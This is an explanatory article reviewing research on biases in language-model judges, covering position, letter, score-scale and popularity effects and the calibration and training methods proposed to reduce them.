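Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured how much order matters when answers are close in quality. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and each of four judges saw all 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. The researchers held the summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, because the longer summary had won 74% of the time on the first drafts. They also varied whether the article came before or after the summaries. In the main test, the judge had to choose A or B.

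Swapping the two summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. The table shows how often each judge chose the same letter in both orders, and so picked a different summary each time.

| Judge | Article first: A twice | Article first: B twice | Summaries first: A twice | Summaries first: B twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
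| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The first summary was always called A, so a fixed preference for that letter can't explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned strongly towards A in one layout and towards B in the other. The letter could still have some effect. Averaging the two layouts should roughly cancel the effect of the article's position, and the average leans towards A for DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b but towards B for the two other judges.

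Some flips are noise. When the researchers repeated identical prompts, GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its verdicts and GPT-OSS-120b changed about 15%. GPT-OSS-120b would therefore flip on about 15% of pairs after a swap even if order had no effect. More than half of its flips may be noise, while nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's are due to order.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives an upper limit on how often noise alone can flip a judge's verdict. If a judge has no slot bias and picks x with probability p in each order, it flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A higher rate means that order is affecting the verdict. The paper's Gemma judge flipped on 78.8% of pairs, about the rate expected from a judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer 88% of the time.

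The summary judges were mostly small or older models, and stronger ones do better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias has almost disappeared from the language-model judges of 2026. Some cheap judges still have a strong position bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. It picked the second summary both times in 794 of those pairs and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no consistent preference for either position on the same data.

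### Why near-ties inflate the flip rate

A prior changes only close verdicts, so the flip rate depends on the pairs as well as on the judge. For example, a judge with a bias of 0.8 and no noise flips whenever m is between −0.8 and 0.8. It flips on 20% of pairs in a test set where m is spread evenly between −4 and 4, and on 80% where m is spread evenly between −1 and 1.

A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), likewise reports that position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. Noise also matters most for such pairs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), judges were most likely to contradict themselves on near-ties, even when the order of the answers stayed the same.

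Zarei and colleagues think their judges chose by position because the summaries were hard to tell apart, but their data support this only indirectly. The summaries in a typical pair were very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.87, where 1 means that a text-comparison model detects no difference. However, the pairs that flipped were hardly more similar than the others (0.876 against 0.868). Two similar texts can also differ in quality if one contains an error.

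A verdict that stays the same when the answers are swapped can still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer. Among pairs where the verdict did not flip, the judges were right on 60% to 69%, so at least three in ten stable verdicts were wrong. When the verdict did flip, the one given in the original order was right 47% to 51% of the time. That figure should be near 50%, because a judge that flips is right in exactly one of the two orders. The paper also trained a simple classifier to predict flips from the judge's internal activity in one order, which could save some of the computation of running both.

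### What an "Equal" option changes

Giving the judge a tie option can still leave its verdicts on near-ties dependent on order. Suppose the judge in the worked example outputs "Equal" whenever its log-odds are between −0.5 and 0.5. With x first, the log-odds are 1.2 and it still picks x. With x second, they are −0.4 and it now outputs "Equal" instead of picking y. The two verdicts are no longer opposite, but they still differ. The judge would output "Equal" in both orders only if the upper limit of the tie range were at least 1.2.

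When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option, outright reversals fell in seven of eight settings, but total disagreement, which also counts pairs tied in only one order, rose in six. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs were tied in only one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", but the extra option changed how it chose between A and B, raising its reversals with the article first from 53.2% to 69.8%.

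The option worked better when the judge compared the summaries on four separate criteria and first wrote a separate analysis of each summary. Compared with judging on the criteria alone, adding both the option and the analyses cut disagreement by 44% to 65% in every setting. But the judges picked a winner less often. They called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons, and chose the same winner twice in only 9% to 29%. There were no human ratings, so it is unclear how many of these ties were correct. Most of the remaining disagreement was about informativeness, where the median rate was 42.7%, compared with 4.0% for fluency.

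### Learning a correction curve

PriDe subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every verdict. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, consider this too simple, and instead learn a curve g that turns the judge's probability for A into a corrected one. They show each pair to the judge in three arrangements:

- p₁ is the probability of A when x is first and called A.
- p₂ is the probability of A when x is second but still called A.
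- p₃ is the probability of A when y is first and called A.

A consistent judge would satisfy g(p₁) = g(p₂), because A means x both times. It would also satisfy g(p₁) + g(p₃) = 1, because A means x once and y once. The method looks for the curve that minimises the sum, over all pairs in the sample, of

[g(p₁) + g(p₃) − 1]² + [g(p₁) − g(p₂)]² − λ[g(p₁) − g(p₃)]²

The last term, with λ = 0.5, discourages a curve that always returns 0.5, which would be perfectly consistent but useless. The curve must also never fall as the judge's probability rises, which preserves the order of the judge's preferences for A. Fitting the curve requires no human labels.

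These three arrangements contain enough information to separate slot bias from letter bias, but the curve takes only the probability of A as input, not which answer came first. If the judge has a slot bias, A needs a different correction in first place than in second, but a single curve applies one compromise correction to both.

Li and colleagues tested six models on three sets of pairwise comparisons. They used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well the verdicts agreed across arrangements, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table shows the averages.

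| Judge | No correction | Contextual calibration | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-14B | 28.7 | 11.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 40.7 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

CalibraEval did best throughout, but its gains were modest, and close to zero for GPT-4o. Contextual calibration made all six judges less consistent, as expected from the problem with empty answers described earlier. Asking the judge to be objective and ignore the order lowered the score for five of the six.

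Accuracy also rose. ChatGPT's, for example, went from 65.3% to 67.1% on RewardBench, a benchmark for judges and reward models. For the main results, the researchers fitted the curve on the whole test set, which takes about three times as many calls to the judge. For ChatGPT, fitting it on a tenth of the data gave most of the improvement.

### Training the bias away

A developer with access to the judge's weights can train it to prefer the same answer in either order. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt, scores them, and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. It normally treats the two orders of a pair of answers as unrelated prompts. If a judge always says A, its responses are all right when the better answer comes first and all wrong when it comes second. Every response in a group then gets the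 same score, so none beats the average and the training does not correct the judge.

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) puts the two orders in one group. The judge gives eight responses in each order, and each response earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It also earns +1 if it agrees with its counterpart in the other order and −1 if it doesn't. Small rewards for length and format are added. Without these, the judge that always says A scores 1 − 1 = 0 for each right response and −1 − 1 = −2 for each wrong one. The average is −1, so training now makes A more likely where it is right and less likely where it is wrong.

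They trained three open models only on human-labelled comparisons where Llama-3.1-8B had been inconsistent. The next table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B picked the same answer in both orders on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.2% | 83.4% |
| PriDe | 46.2% | 86.1% |
| CalibraEval | 42.1% | 79.1% |
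| Ordinary GRPO | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | 88.0% | 91.6% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on labelled comparisons. The new method added seven points for the small model and one for the large one. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 77.6%, and ordinary GRPO accounts for all but two points of that gain. CalibraEval did worse than PriDe here and made Qwen3-32B less consistent than it was without correction. This contradicts Li and colleagues' results, possibly because the curve was fitted on only a small sample here.

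After training, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also changed the letters and the order separately. On JudgeBench, the trained Llama model gave consistent verdicts on 79.0% of pairs when only the letters changed, and on 45.5% when only the order changed. Order also mattered more than letters on two of the other three judging benchmarks, whereas the 2023 exam experiments found that letters mattered more.

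The exception was PreferenceBench, where consistency was 87.2% under ordinary swaps but only 62.8% when the letters alone changed and 66.9% when the order alone did. Training on ordinary swaps pushes s + l towards zero, and the judge may have got there through a bias towards the first slot that cancelled an equal bias against the letter A. These biases would reappear as soon as a developer changed the labels. But accuracy also fell under the separate changes, so the model may simply have handled the unfamiliar layouts poorly.

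The three methods need different kinds of access. PriDe and CalibraEval need the probabilities of the verdict tokens. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that commercial services rarely provide these. A developer can estimate them by repeated sampling, but this adds a lot of computation to a method that otherwise needs little. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from GPT-3.5-turbo. Permutation-aware GRPO needs the model's weights and labelled comparisons for training, but the trained judge then needs no extra computation to run. Running both orders and accepting only matching verdicts doesn't require token probabilities, weights or labelled comparisons.

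### Is frequency behind the letter effect?

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model may favour "A" because it appears more often in English than "D". The benchmark found that some models avoided D, but the paper acknowledges that moving the correct answers around cannot show whether they were avoiding the letter or its position. GYROval cites a similar result, a preference for A across 43 models that persisted when the options were in random order. Randomising the order cannot separate the two effects either if the first option is still called A.

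"Frequency" can also mean either how often a letter appears as a word or how often it is the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. A is far more common than B, C or D as a word, but the four letters should be about equally common as answers, since exam writers tend to spread the correct answers around. A prior based on word frequency would strongly favour A in almost every model, while one based on answer frequency would be weaker and could favour any letter.

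Most of the evidence suggests that the labels themselves don't cause the bias. In the 2023 exams, Llama-30B leaned towards A and B, but GPT-3.5-turbo leaned towards B and C. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues expected the training data to explain such preferences, but found no consistent pattern among models of different sizes trained on the same data. Those models saw each letter equally often, so frequency alone cannot explain why they differ. Adding five worked examples to the prompt turned Llama-30B's bias against C into a bias towards it. In *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, Llama 3.3 favoured the second option and DeepSeek V3 tended to avoid the last one, whether the options had letters or numbers, which looks more like a preference for positions than for labels.

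There is better evidence that a letter's frequency as an answer matters. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on questions with either two or ten options, then tested them on ten-option questions with the correct answers spread evenly from A to J. After two-option training, the models chose A and B too often. After ten-option training, their choices were close to even, and the original models were in between. The models had adapted to the answers they saw in training, but because A and B are normally also the first two options in the list, the models may have learned to prefer those positions rather than the letters.

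A proper test would estimate l for many pairs of labels whose frequencies are known. If frequency is the cause, l should grow with the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' frequencies, vanish when the labels are equally common, and change sign when they are swapped. The same test would work for verdict words such as SAFE and UNSAFE, or for the digits 1 and 2 used in place of those words. Li and colleagues tried A/B, a/b, Alice/Bob and X/Y, but they compared how consistent the verdicts were, not which label the judge preferred.

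## Do judges favour particular scores?

A scoring judge chooses a number much as a pairwise judge chooses a letter, and it can favour one number regardless of the answer. The preference may be for the digit itself, which is a label bias, or for a position on the scale, such as second from the top, however that position is labelled.

### How a favourite score distorts a comparison

A fixed preference for one score makes answers of different quality look alike, even though every answer gets the same treatment. In this example, a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5, and its prior triples the weight of the score 4.

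| Answer | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better, without the prior | 10.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 5 | 4.40 |
| Worse, without the prior | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 3 | 3.60 |
| Better, with the prior | 5.6% | 66.7% | 27.8% | 4 | 4.22 |
| Worse, with the prior | 27.8% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 4 | 3.78 |

If the judge reports its most likely score, a two-point lead becomes a tie. If it reports the mean, the lead shrinks from 0.80 to 0.44. Ties are a problem for training methods such as GRPO, which learn only from score differences within a group.

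*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ties were pervasive when judges rated single answers without a reference. It also found that when a judge rated the same response ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response.

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) found compressed gaps between scores in a medical task. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored patients' drawings of a clock from 0 to 5, using a test set with about 100 drawings at each score. The models often gave a 1 to drawings that deserved 0 and a 4 to drawings that deserved 5. Some of this is unavoidable, because any error on a 0 must be upwards. But an image model trained on the task, with almost the same average error as GPT-5, produced scores spread much like the true ones. Showing GPT-5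 five examples of every score did not remove the compression. GPT-5 was still within one point on 92% of drawings, so a tester who looked only at that figure would miss the compression.

### Which scores judges favour

In an early study, *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) had a model grade 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, and the grades clustered on multiples of 5. Across all their datasets, the strongest preference was for 65. Human graders also favour round numbers, so the clustering shows a preference for certain scores but not how much that preference reduces accuracy.

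In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) had small open models rate translations in seven language pairs on a scale from 0 to 9. For most pairs, the instruction-tuned models' scores clustered around 8, even though the human ratings were spread differently in each pair. The more tightly a model's scores clustered, the less they tended to agree with the human ratings (a correlation of −0.60).

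Different judges favour different scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score of 5 to more than half of the answers it graded, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small favoured 4.

### Changing the prompt but not the answer

Li, Dou and colleagues also tested how much a score depends on the way the prompt presents the scale. They took a rubric that lists the scores from 1 to 5 and reversed or shuffled the order, or replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals. In a further test, they added a reference answer labelled with a score. The table shows how often each judge's score changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with human ratings.

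| Judge | Reversed rubric | Shuffled rubric | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Mistral Small | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

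Most of the changes were small, averaging 1.2 points for GPT-4o under the reversed rubric. GPT-4o also agreed with human ratings about as well as before. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match, rose from 0.57 to 0.58 with the reversed rubric and to 0.59 with the shuffled one. Li, Dou and colleagues advise against shuffling because it usually made the other four judges less accurate, but GPT-4o improved on three of the four benchmarks.

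The reference answer had the largest effect on most judges' scores, but it also gives the judge useful information, so not all of those changes are errors. A reference with a score of 5 gave some of the best agreement with human ratings. References with scores from 1 to 4 pulled several judges' scores towards the reference's score. The researchers had seen a similar effect in their work at Ant Group, where adding one example of a 4-point response to a judge's prompt shifted the judge's scores for unrelated responses.

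The range of numbers on the scale can also affect how well a judge's scores agree with human ratings. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models to rate the coherence of the SummEval summaries on a five-point scale that ran from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. For Llama-3.1-8B, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.31 on the usual 1–5 scale, 0.26 on 2–6 and 0.43 on 3–7. Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, did best on 1–5.

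Newer work also finds that scores are sensitive to the scale. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), shifting the range lowered normalised scores by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, while some irregular scales raised scores on other benchmarks. The scale affected scores more on tasks that call for judgement than on those with a checkable answer. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales on six benchmarks and found that models agreed with people best overall on a 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. Developers comparing two systems should at least use the same scale and rubric for both.

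### Why the mean beats the most likely score

A judge that outputs its most likely score discards the rest of its probabilities. The mean keeps them, by weighting each score by its probability. For the better answer in the opening example, with the prior, it is

3 × 0.056 + 4 × 0.667 + 5 × 0.278 = 4.22

Both answers have 4 as their most likely score, but the worse answer has a lower mean, 3.78. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves more generally that two different score distributions can have the same most likely score but different means.

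Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods using four judges and two sets of answer pairs with known preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, which covered both scoring and pairwise judging. When judges scored each RewardBench answer separately from 1 to 9, without writing out their reasoning, the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

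Ties account for nearly all of this gain. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and a tie counts as half right. On those pairs the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time, which adds 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, where the mean was right 69% of the time, and the same calculation gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points.

A finer scale is a poor substitute for taking the mean score. With 99 possible scores instead of 9, Llama's most likely scores still tied on 24% of pairs, and GPT-4o's ties rose slightly, to 20%. One would expect this if judges keep giving the same few scores.

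Taking the mean of the score distribution helps less when the judge writes an explanation before scoring, because the explanation narrows the distribution. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution fell from 10% of the scale's length to 4%, and the gain from using the mean fell from 4.0 points to 2.3. Wang and colleagues tested only brief explanations and did not try averaging scores over many runs with explanations, which might restore some of the lost spread.

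### Correcting scores with random numbers

The mean breaks ties but does not remove the prior, as the shrunken lead in the example shows. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, try to measure the prior by asking the judge for random numbers. A model with no preference would give every number the same probability, so they treat any deviation as bias.

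They used ChatGPT to write 100 versions of a request for a random integer within the judge's score range. They kept the ten with the lowest perplexity and averaged the judge's probabilities for each number y over those ten, which gives P_random(y). The correction for each number is

B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y)

where U(y) is the uniform probability, or 0.2 on a five-point scale. When the judge scores a real text, they add the correction to its logits l(y):

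corrected P(y) = softmax(l(y) + λB(y))

Softmax turns logits into probabilities. The strength λ lies between 0.1 and 1 and was chosen using texts with human scores. The final score is the mean of the corrected distribution.

Suppose a judge asked for a random number from 0 to 4 gives 3 a probability of 0.5 and each other number 0.125. Then B(3) is ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, and B for each other number is ln(0.2/0.125), or +0.47. With λ = 0.5, the log-odds of 3 against any other score fall by 0.5 × 1.39, or 0.69, which halves the odds.

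U(y) is the same for every score, so it cancels in the softmax. With λ = 1, the method is contextual calibration with a request for a random number in place of "N/A". Adjusting λ gives the method an advantage in comparisons because it uses human scores, which contextual calibration does not need.

Asato and colleagues tested a plain version of the request and a task version, which puts the judging instructions in front of it. The judges were five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Mistral and Prometheus, which is trained specifically for judging. They rated the helpfulness of assistant answers, the coherence of summaries, and how similar or related two sentences are in meaning. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100. It includes distribution calibration, which reweights the judge's scores to match the spread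 of human scores and was tested by Sato and colleagues.

| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Distribution calibration | Random numbers, plain | Random numbers, with task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers | 13.0 | 15.6 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Sentence similarity | 61.9 | 68.1 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Sentence relatedness | 56.3 | 62.8 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |

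The task version did best on summaries and sentence similarity, and contextual calibration did best on the other two tasks. The wins for random numbers depend heavily on Llama. Without it, the task version and contextual calibration both average 43.0 on summaries and are 0.3 points apart on similarity.

Llama's gain on sentence similarity, from 7.5 to 47.0, also reflects an unusually low starting score. An earlier Japanese paper on the plain version of the method, *LLMにおけるスコアリングバイアスの緩和* (安里, 小田 and colleagues, 2026), reported a score of 54.3 for the same model on the same benchmark without correction, possibly because the prompt was different. In that paper, the method performed about as well as contextual calibration, and only two of its fifteen results differed significantly from those without correction.

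Most of the judges gave most assistant answers a 3, although the most common human score was 4. They rarely chose 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made 3 even more likely. The rubric may explain the overuse of 3, since it reserved 4 for answers that address the request "perfectly and comprehensively", and a judge can nearly always find something to add. This points to a more basic weakness in the correction, because asking for random numbers cannot detect a preference that comes from the rubric's wording.

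The strength of the correction is also hard to set. When Asato and colleagues allowed λ values up to 10, the task version's average on summaries fell from 38.0 to 31.4, because the best value on the tuning texts was often wrong for the test texts.

Fujinuma estimates the prior from a smaller model of the same family instead, since related models tend to favour the same scores. Contrastive decoding subtracts a multiple of the small model's log-probabilities from the judge's. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's correlation with human ratings from 0.39 to 0.44, averaged over the four score ranges. It also needs human ratings to set the multiple separately for each range.

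### Where the favourite numbers come from

Some digits are much more common than others in training text. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that digits in a large open training corpus closely follow Benford's law, under which a number begins with the digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The law gives 30% for 1, 10% for 4 and 5% for 8. Models showed a similar skew towards small digits on numerical problems whose correct answers had evenly distributed digits, so digit frequency probably affects what models write.

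But judges mostly favour high scores, such as 4 out of 5 or 8 out of 9, whereas a prior based on raw digit frequency would make 1 about six times as likely as 8. Frequency could still matter if 4 and 8 are especially common as ratings, for example in reviews, but none of these studies counted ratings in training text.

The renaming experiment also suggests that judges favour a rank rather than a particular label. Replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals left most judges' overall spread of scores much the same, so a judge that favoured 4 still favoured the second-best grade under its new name. The frequency of the token "4" cannot explain that. However, these judges wrote feedback before scoring, so the score token's own frequency may have had little influence on the score.

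The one good example of a preference for a digit comes from Qwen2.5-7B. On the 0–4 scale, its highest logit was for 2, the middle score. On the 2–6 scale it again overused 2, even though 2 was now the worst score. Raw frequency doesn't explain even this preference well, since 1 is more common than 2 and was also available on the 0–4 scale.

Instruction tuning is a better-supported cause. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10. Tuned models strongly favoured 7, while the choices of their base model were much closer to uniform. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), the tuned model chose less uniformly than its base model in all 15 usable pairs, and the usual choices were 3 from 1–5 and 7 from 1–10. Both models in each pair had learnt from the same pretraining text, so its digit frequencies alone cannot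 explain the difference.

The favourite numbers also seem to reflect ideas about which numbers look random more than habits with particular tokens. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the main model chose 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52% of requests when the prompt ruled out 42. Judges' favourite scores, such as 4, 8 and 65, are mostly different from these numbers, which is another reason to measure a judge's preference on its own scoring prompt.

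Sato and colleagues compared how base and tuned models score. Scores clustered around 8 only after tuning, but they caution that the base models may have looked unbiased because they followed the instructions poorly and scored almost at random. The tuned model agreed better with human ratings in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons, and all four exceptions involved Gemma. Going back to the base model would therefore usually make the judge worse, even though the base model's scores are more evenly spread.

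## Do judges favour well-known names?

Some names appear in training text thousands of times as often as others, so names are a good test for a frequency-driven prior. In the tests so far, language models slightly favour popular names. Labels that carry a reputation or a rating can have much larger effects, but those effects depend on what the label means.

### First names

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had five small open models choose between pairs of first names 300,000 times. Each prompt contained a sentence with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked which name fitted better. The names came from the 500 most popular for American girls and boys in the 1980s and in the 2010s.

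They then estimated how much each feature added to the log-odds of choosing the second name. Greater popularity added 0.03 to 0.58, depending on the model. Female names had an advantage of 0.25 to 0.79 over male names, and the name listed first had an advantage of 0.91 to 3.09. Phi-3.5-mini had the largest popularity and order effects. If the two names were otherwise equal, it would choose the second about 4% of the time, and the popularity effect would raise this only to about 7%.

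This is weak evidence about judging. The models filled in blanks rather than assessing anyone's work, and the task had no right answer. A popular name is also a sensible guess for an unknown person, because more people have it. The study also provides little evidence about rare names, since even the 500th most popular name is fairly familiar.

Frequency can also affect how a model reads a name. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually gives common strings a token of their own and splits rare ones. For example, "Emily" may be one token and "Emilee" two, "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 names had their own token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 had one in all 12.

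As expected, more common names were more likely to have their own token. Each increase of one standard deviation in log frequency multiplied the odds by 2.94. After adjusting for frequency and length, male names still had 3.36 times the odds of female names, and names associated with Black Americans had 0.42 times the odds of names associated with white Americans. A test for racial or gender bias that swaps one name for another may therefore also change the number of tokens in the input.

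Nayeem and Rafiei next built 200 pairs of names with similar frequency and length and the same associations with race and gender. In each pair, one name was a single token in all three models they tested, and the other was split into two or three tokens. In prompts about hiring, lending, fellowships and medical assessment, they measured how strongly the models' intermediate layers favoured adjectives such as "excellent" over ones such as "lacking". The results differed systematically between single-token and split names. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting a name causes the difference, because they could not see how often each name appeared in the models' training text. Bhetwal and colleagues found no visible effect of token count on their models' choices, but the popular names they used probably vary little in token count.

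### Comparing famous and obscure things

A judge that checks facts has to compare places, people and organisations, some much more famous than others. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on ten kinds of comparison, using questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They also asked each model separately for the two numbers behind each comparison, to see whether it knew enough to answer correctly.

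The effect of popularity is hard to isolate here because popularity is often a good clue. Mount Everest, for example, is famous because it is the tallest mountain. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built a set of questions in which the larger item was also the more popular one exactly half the time. They balanced three other features in the same way: whether the larger item came first, whether its name was associated with words like "longest", and whether the model's own numbers gave the right ranking. All 16 combinations appeared equally often, so the effect of one feature could not be mistaken for the effect of another.

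The measure of each effect is a risk ratio, which is the model's accuracy when a feature points to the right answer divided by its accuracy when the feature points to the wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, the ratio is 1.2.

| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of the two names | up to almost 2 |
| The model's own numbers | up to about 1.5, in the largest models |
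| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with words like "longest" | about 1.05 to 1.15 |

The popularity effect was small but appeared in models of every size. It may arise because the models associate an item's fame with its size, rather than because they prefer famous names. The correct answer was the smaller item in half the prompts, so a model that simply favoured the famous name would gain accuracy on one half and lose it on the other, whereas the overall ratio was above 1. Lehmann and colleagues measured popularity by page views, which are only a proxy for how often a name appears in training text.

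The largest models tended to use their own numbers when those numbers were accurate, while the smallest followed the surface clues regardless. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but they sometimes seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it.

### PopMCQ's evidence for popularity bias

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger popularity effect. Its benchmark, PopMCQ, has 12,210 factual multiple-choice questions from four existing datasets. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question. All options were scored for popularity using Wikipedia page views, scaled so that the most popular option in each question scores 1. Each question appeared in six versions with different wrong options.

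The table shows averages over 22 open models and the four datasets. The correlation is between whether the model was right and how popular its chosen option was, so a negative number means that popular choices were more often wrong. The last column shows accuracy after applying PopDebias, the correction proposed in the same paper.

| Version | Wrong options | Accuracy | Correlation | Accuracy with PopDebias |
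|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Random | 42.5% | −0.29 | 49.6% |
| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | −0.88 | 75.8% |
| Gradient | Decreasing popularity, all above the right answer | 42.4% | −0.75 | 64.5% |
| Direct contest | The most popular and two of medium popularity | 40.1% | −0.57 | 55.9% |
| Reverse | All less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | +0.19 | 45.8% |
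| None of the above | One very popular and two obscure | 14.5% | −0.48 | 25.9% |

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models systematically prefer popular wrong answers to less popular right ones. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the right answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the same model's correlation in the popular trap was −0.89, and the paper reports that it chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time.

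They also tried to rule out ignorance as the cause. Five models first answered the MuSiQue questions without seeing any options. On the questions they got right, the models then scored only 52.0% in the popular trap, and in 99.8% of their errors they picked an option more popular than the right answer.

The 99.8% is a result of the design. Every wrong option in the popular trap is more popular than the right one, so any wrong answer is a more popular option. The figure should be 100%, and the missing 0.2% presumably comes from irregularities in the data.

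The design also explains most of the correlation. Suppose the right answer always has a popularity of 0.1 and the three wrong ones have 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. A model that ignores popularity, is right 45% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options would have a correlation of −0.91. Random guessing would give −0.77. Real questions vary more than this, but a correlation near −0.88 can clearly arise without any preference for popular names.

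The 52.0% can't be attributed to popularity because there is no comparison with the same models' accuracy on the same questions with random wrong options. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.5% on the questions it had already answered correctly without options, almost the same as its 33.6% on all the questions. This looks more like trouble with the multiple-choice format than a bias toward famous names.

### Did popular options mislead the models?

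Accuracy is a better test of the paper's claim. If popular wrong options attract models, accuracy should be lowest in the popular trap and highest in the reverse version. The open models scored 43.8% in the popular trap and 43.3% in the reverse version. On EntityQuestions, which supplies more than three quarters of the questions, average accuracy rose from 44.9% with random wrong options to 51.0% in the popular trap. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous options can be irrelevant to the question, so they are easy to rule out. This is plausible, but if so, the versions also differ in how believable the wrong options are, which could hide a real popularity effect.

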